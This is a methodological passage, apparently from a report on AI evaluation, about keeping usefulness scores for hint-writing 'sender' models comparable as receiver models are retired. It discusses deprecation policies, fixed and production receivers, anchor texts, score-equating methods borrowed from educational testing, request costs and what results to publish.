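Moving to another platform also changes the serving software, and possibly the filters. A laboratory that plans to switch should score the same hints on both platforms before the first one closes. If it waits, it cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the platform or from chance.

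### Preserved weights without access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

The commitment gives researchers no right to use the stored weights. Anthropic writes that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies" and that it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it sets no date. A restored model might still not reproduce an old score, because the promise does not mention the serving software, system prompts or filters used with the weights.

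Claude Opus 3 is an exception because Anthropic kept it available after retiring it in January 2026, both to paying users of its chatbot and by request on the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers found the model's character unusually interesting, and it does not promise the same for other models. A team that picks a receiver for its low price or average ability therefore cannot count on keeping access after the model is retired.

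OpenAI says that developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team. This might suit a large company with an application to protect, but a university group that wants to repeat 400 tasks probably couldn't afford it. Neither OpenAI's deprecations page nor Google's contains a promise to preserve model weights.

### Settings and tools that disappear

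Requests to a current model may fail if they use an older study's settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling parameters from its API version dated October 21, 2026, which now returns an error for any request that includes them. Earlier API versions return the same error for Claude 4.7 and later models if any of these parameters is set to a non-default value. Google deprecated the same three parameters in July.

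Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 in their study of drift, so a team could not repeat their method exactly on these Claude models. Being unable to set a low temperature matters little for measuring the gain, since averaging over several runs reduces noise better. It matters more for detecting changes, because the B3IT test needs a temperature of zero and so could not run on these models as designed.

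Providers also withdraw tools that store other parts of an experiment. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard, including the graders, and for the reusable prompts that developers stored on its servers. A laboratory without its own copies would lose its grading rules and task wording even if the receiver remained available.

### Choosing a receiver by purpose

To find out whether senders improve between 2026 and 2031, a laboratory should use a fixed receiver. A five-year series using production models that last 14 months would need at least five receivers, and each change of receiver could move the scores as much as a real improvement in the senders.

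The laboratory's scores become less relevant as the fixed receiver ages. The laboratory can measure that loss by also scoring a few senders on a production model each year. If the gain keeps rising on the fixed receiver but falls to zero on production models, customers have little reason to use the series.

A company deciding whether to deploy a sender can measure its usefulness directly only with the production model inside the company's own application. This gives up repeatability, so the company should treat the result as temporary. When the provider announces that the model will be retired, the company should measure the replacement's accuracy both with and without the sender's output. If it measures only accuracy with that output, it may see that the new system works well and keep paying for a sender that no longer helps.

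A fixed receiver can still save money at an earlier stage. A company with 20 candidate senders could score them all on an open-weight model and test the best five in its application. Narrowing the list to one would be risky because senders with similar scores often swap ranks on a different receiver. The first round could also eliminate a sender whose help only a stronger model can use, so it is worth keeping one or two candidates that write for expert readers.

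A fixed receiver is usually better for training a sender, because training needs tens of thousands of calls and a reward that doesn't change. However, the sender is then less well fitted to the model that will eventually read its advice. Testing the sender on the production model after training shows how much of the gain carries over. In Asawa and colleagues' study, that depended on the task.

Training directly on the production model makes sense when the sender will serve only that model, for example if the plans have to work with one company's tools and system prompt. The laboratory should pin a snapshot and make sure training will finish well before the retirement date. A preview model is a poor choice, since two weeks' notice of retirement may be shorter than the remaining training. Once the provider retires the snapshot, the laboratory will have to retest the sender and may have to retrain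 it, so it should consider the cost of both when first deciding whether to train on the production model.

The right receiver for checking a published claim is the model version the paper used. If that version is no longer available, a team can recompute the score from stored responses, or run a new experiment on a substitute to see whether the finding extends to another model.

Two teams that follow the provider's advice on a substitute model can end up with different receivers if they do so a year apart. Anthropic now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, the snapshot whose deprecation interrupted the code-repair study described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not exist when that snapshot retired in October 2025.

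If the substitute also shows a clear gain, the original claim becomes more credible. A much smaller gain is harder to interpret. Suppose a paper reports that hints repair 30% of the receiver's failures and cause no new ones, which gives a gain of 12 points at a baseline of 60%. On a substitute with a baseline of 90%, the same repair rate gives a gain of only 3 points. Without the original baseline and repair rate, a team that measures 3 points could easily report a failed replication, even though its result matches the paper's repair rate.

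Authors who expect others to check their work can avoid much of this difficulty by scoring the hints on an open-weight receiver as well as the production model. Other teams can then rerun the open-weight scoring for as long as they have the files and suitable hardware. They can't rerun the production scoring once the provider retires the snapshot, but a successful open-weight rerun would rule out some explanations for a disagreement, such as an error in the tasks or the grading program.

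## Comparing scores obtained from different receivers

A laboratory that scores sender A on one receiver and, a year later, sender B on that receiver's successor cannot compare the two gains directly. But if it also scores the same stored texts, called anchor texts, on both receivers, it can measure how differently the receivers respond and adjust for that. The anchor texts come from a third sender that never changes.

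### The procedure

1. Before the first date, choose a known sender, preferably an open-weight model that can write texts for new tasks later. Have it write one text per task without seeing any receiver's attempt, and store the texts.
2. On each date, give the receiver every task without help, with the anchor text and with the new sender's text. Mix these requests over the same few days so that a fault in the service affects all of them.
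3. Report the gain from the anchor texts, the gain from the new sender's texts, and the difference.
4. When the provider announces that it will retire the snapshot, score every stored text on both the old snapshot and its successor within the same few weeks.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends a similar overlap when an agent benchmark changes, keeping the same tasks in both versions where possible. It warns that the link between versions holds only for the kind of system tested. A link based on a receiver inside a coding agent therefore may not hold for the same model without the agent software.

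If the laboratory still has sender A's texts, it can score them alongside sender B's on the new receiver and compare the two without anchors. Anchors are necessary when A's texts are lost or unpublished. They also help when the laboratory replaces its tasks after A has been retired, because A can no longer write hints for the new tasks.

### Two years, two answers

Suppose the laboratory gets these results, in percentage points except for the ratio:

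| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the anchor texts | 20 | 12 |
| Gain from the new sender | 26 (sender A) | 17 (sender B) |
| New sender minus anchors | 6 | 5 |
| New sender ÷ anchors | 1.30 | 1.42 |

A ranks above B on raw gains and on differences, but below B on ratios. Each comparison makes a different assumption about how much A's texts would gain in year 2. Comparing raw gains assumes that they would still gain 26 points, which is implausible because the anchors' gain fell by 8 points. Comparing differences assumes that every sender's gain falls by the same number of points with the new receiver, so A would gain 18 and beat B. Comparing ratios assumes that every gain shrinks by the same proportion, so A would gain 26 × 0.6 = 15.6 and lose to B.

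The correct assumption depends on why the anchors lost 8 points. Suppose that the baseline rose from 50% to 70% because the receiver became more capable, and that the hints do no harm. Then the headroom fell from 50 points to 30, and the anchors repaired 40% of the failures in both years. If A's repair rate of 52% also stayed the same, A would gain 15.6 points, as the ratio predicts.

Now suppose the receiver used to lose 8 points for badly formatted answers, but only when it had no hint to copy the format from. An update fixes the formatting, so the baseline rises from 50% to 58% and accuracy with the anchors stays at 70%. A's aided accuracy would also stay at 76%, so its gain would be 18 points, as the difference predicts.

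Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the gains alone, but the baselines make one explanation much more likely than the other. If the hints also do harm, both rules may be inexact, because harm rates can differ between senders.

Random variation also matters. With one run on 400 tasks and baselines of 50% and 70%, the 1-point gap between the differences of 6 and 5 has a standard error of about 4 points. The baseline cancels out of differences, so an error in measuring it doesn't affect them, but ratios become unstable when the anchors gain little. If the anchors gain 2 points and a new sender gains 4, the ratio is 2, but a one-point error in the baseline would change it to 1.67 or 3.

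### How examiners link two test papers

Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new version of a test. As Kolen (1988) explains, a student who takes an easier version could have an unfair advantage, so testing programs adjust the scores for difficulty.

One common method is to repeat some questions. Suppose a spring exam and an autumn exam have 100 questions each and share 20. Both classes average 14 on the shared questions, but the spring class averages 70 on the whole exam and the autumn class 65. The classes seem equally able, so the autumn exam is probably about 5 points harder. If the autumn class had averaged only 12 on the shared questions, some of the gap would come from a difference in ability between the classes. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for these calculations, states explicitly that this reasoning assumes the shared questions capture all of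 the difference in ability.

For usefulness scores, senders are like students and receivers are like exam papers. Anchor texts are therefore more like students who take both papers than like questions that appear in both. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of a standard handbook on educational measurement, calls giving both papers to the same students the simplest design and notes that it can work with relatively few test-takers. Its weakness is that people get tired or learn from the first paper, but stored texts do neither. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same advantage to link parts of large benchmarks through language models that answer questions from every part.

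Moses reserves the word "equating" for conversions that make two sets of scores interchangeable, and lists six requirements:

- Both tests measure the same thing.
- The conditions are the same.
- Both tests are highly and equally reliable.
- Test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion is the same whichever group of people it is based on.
- Converting a score and then converting it back returns the original score.

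Two receivers will often fail several of these conditions. Explanations of basic steps may raise scores with a weak receiver, while rare facts raise them with a strong one, so the two sets of scores measure different kinds of usefulness. Senders with high harm rates may score better with the weak receiver. A receiver with little headroom also separates senders less reliably.

The laboratory can test the requirement that the conversion be the same for different groups of senders by calculating it once from senders built on Qwen models and once from the others. If the two conversions differ, the scores are at best comparable in Moses's weaker sense, which depends on the group used, and the laboratory should name its anchor senders next to any converted score.

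### Checking the link with several anchor senders

A single anchor sender cannot show whether the new receiver lowers every sender's gain by the same number of points or shrinks all gains in proportion, but three anchor senders can if their gains are far enough apart.

| Anchor sender | Year 1 gain | Year 2, if all lose 8 points | Year 2, if all shrink by 40% | Year 2, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
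| Weak | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Strong | 30 | 22 | 18 | 19 |

The measured gains in this example fit neither rule exactly. Moses gives a linear conversion that covers cases in between by matching the average and the spread of the two sets of scores:

converted gain = year 2 average + (year 2 spread ÷ year 1 spread) × (year 1 gain − year 1 average)

The spread here is the standard deviation, which in year 2 is 0.7 times its year 1 value. Sender A's 26 points become 12 + 0.7 × (26 − 20) = 16.2, which is 0.8 points below B's 17. That difference is too small to show that B is better.

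Scores on real AI tests also fail to follow the simplest rule, in which every system's score shifts by the same amount from one test to another. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined seven AI systems that METR, an organization that evaluates AI, had measured with two versions of its test of how long a task a system can complete. The scores were 1.2 times as spread out in the new version (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39) on a logarithmic scale, where a constant ratio would appear as an equal shift. Costa also compared six models on two knowledge tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the scores was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98, close to an equal shift, in log odds. Whether a change in a test looks like an equal shift therefore depends partly on the units.

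Costa's comparisons had only six or seven systems in common, so they could reliably detect that a slope differed from 1 only if the difference was at least about 25%. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems. A laboratory with three anchor senders can therefore recognize a large departure from a rule, but cannot confirm that the rule holds exactly. Moses repeats a rule of thumb from educational testing that the shared part should be at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, but this applies to questions and does not establish how many anchor senders are enough.

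The anchors should also cover the range of gains the laboratory expects from new senders. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a reusable set of anchor questions for language models and warns that the set becomes uninformative for a model outside the range it was built for. The paper addresses this by generating new questions near that model's limit. A laboratory whose new senders outperform all its anchors can similarly add a stronger anchor sender while the current receiver is still available.

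The anchors are worth testing before use. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied a different use of anchors, in which a judge model compares every model's answers with those of one anchor model. Even with the best anchor tested, 39% of the comparisons were ties, which do not help to rank the models. The paper recommends running a small trial first and publishing how informative the anchor was. For usefulness scores, the trial could count the tasks on which the anchor text changes the receiver's result, because an anchor that almost never changes the result provides little information about the receiver.

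If one anchor's gain changes very differently from the rest, the laboratory should look for a cause, such as a new filter that blocks the anchor's texts. If it finds and reports a cause, it can exclude that anchor. If several anchors change order by more than random variation allows, senders and receivers interact too strongly for any single conversion to work.

### A common scale for senders and receivers

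Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a more ambitious kind of link, which is the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, even though few models have taken all the benchmarks. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. If capability is higher by 1, it is 73% with α = 1 and 88% with α = 2.

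Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since the method relies on different models being tested on the same benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Using other benchmarks instead made little difference to the estimates.

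A laboratory could apply the method to usefulness by replacing models with senders and benchmarks with receivers. It would fit the formula to aided accuracy rather than gain, because the formula cannot produce the negative values that a gain can take. "No hint" would count as one more sender, whose score on each receiver is the baseline. In the two-year example with baselines of 50% and 70%, setting "no hint" to 0 and the anchors to 1 gives sender A a score of 1.36 and sender B a score of 1.57, so B is ahead.

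This result depends on the receiver's change affecting its aided and unaided answers consistently. In the formatting case, only the unaided answers improved, and the formula cannot represent such a change. The same calculation gives A 1.36 and B 1.48, which puts B ahead even though A's texts would gain 18 points and B's would gain 17.

The method also assumes that one number can describe each sender, so it predicts the same order of senders on every receiver. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which fits a similar curve for each benchmark, acknowledges this limit and offers an optional correction for models that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Senders could differ in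 the same way, as when Qwen-based senders gained more from a Qwen receiver.

Existing data also make a common scale hard to build. Most usefulness studies use their own tasks and few receivers, so their results seldom overlap. A common scale would require scoring texts from several senders on many receivers, with the same tasks and prompts. The accuracies would also have to stay away from 0% and 100%, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them.

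### Fixed and production receivers together

For a laboratory that publishes usefulness scores regularly, a good compromise is to use two or three fixed receivers for continuity and one production receiver, identified by snapshot and date, for relevance. The fixed receivers should come from different model families and differ in strength.

The fixed receivers also help explain changes in the production results. If the anchors' gain falls on the production receiver but stays the same on the fixed ones, the production model or its service has probably changed. If it falls on all the receivers, the laboratory should first check its grading program and prompts.

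The laboratory should publish the gain on each receiver separately instead of averaging the gains. Suppose sender A gains 20, 15 and 13 points on the fixed receivers and nothing on the production receiver, while sender B gains 12 points on all four. Both average 12, but only B helps current users. An average would also change abruptly whenever the laboratory replaced the production receiver, even if every sender stayed the same.

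The number of requests to each receiver on each date is

requests = tasks × (1 + anchor senders + new senders) × runs

where the 1 stands for the baseline. With 400 tasks, three anchor senders, two new senders and four runs, this is 400 × 6 × 4 = 9,600. Three fixed receivers and one production receiver need 38,400 requests in total, of which only 9,600 go through a commercial API. At an assumed price of 1 cent per request, the API requests cost $96. Ten runs would take 24,000 API requests and cost $240.

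Scoring everything on both a snapshot and its successor before the snapshot retires takes 19,200 requests, or 9,600 if the laboratory has just scored the old snapshot. The two new senders also have to write 800 texts. A grading model would add one request per answer, and an agent may need dozens of requests per task.

Half of the 9,600 requests go to the anchors. Running the anchors fewer times would save money, but any error in their gain would affect every comparison that uses them.

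### What to publish

Once the receiver is gone, later readers can work only with what the laboratory saved.

| Published item | What a reader can still do without the receiver |
|---|---|
| Tasks, sender outputs and anchor texts | Score the same texts on another receiver |
| Every receiver response, with and without help, labeled by task and run | Grade the answers again and recalculate every accuracy, gain, repair rate, harm rate and standard error |
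| Grading program | Reproduce the published score and test other grading rules |
| Date and time of each request | Compare results before and after a known fault or update |
| Model name returned with each response | Find redirected requests and calculate the gain without them |
| Prompts, settings, platform and region | Repeat the set-up on a substitute and check whether length limits cut off answers |
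| Baseline accuracy | Calculate headroom and, from the gain, aided accuracy |
| Repair and harm rates | Predict the gain at another baseline if the rates stay the same |
| Gain from each anchor sender | Link the scores to those from a later receiver |

The summary figures are especially important if a contract or privacy rule prevents the laboratory from publishing the responses. Suppose a paper reports a baseline of 50%, a repair rate of 44% and a harm rate of 4%, which give a gain of 20 points. A reader can calculate that the same rates would give a gain of 10.4 points at a baseline of 70%. A reader who had only the baseline and the gain, and assumed that the hints did no harm, would predict a gain of 12 points.

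The record should include region and account type because a provider may serve different configurations under one name to different users or in different places, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out. Results should also be broken down by type of task. When Chishti and colleagues compared several Claude models, the code for database queries and logins remained stable, while the output of structured-output tasks changed more. Their test was small, but an average gain across all tasks could hide the same pattern.

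If the laboratory publishes the tasks and anchor texts, later receivers may be trained on them. The laboratory can publish a random half and keep the other half private. If the baseline on a later receiver rises much more on the published tasks than on the private ones, that receiver was probably trained on the published tasks, and the laboratory should use only the private half to link scores across receivers.
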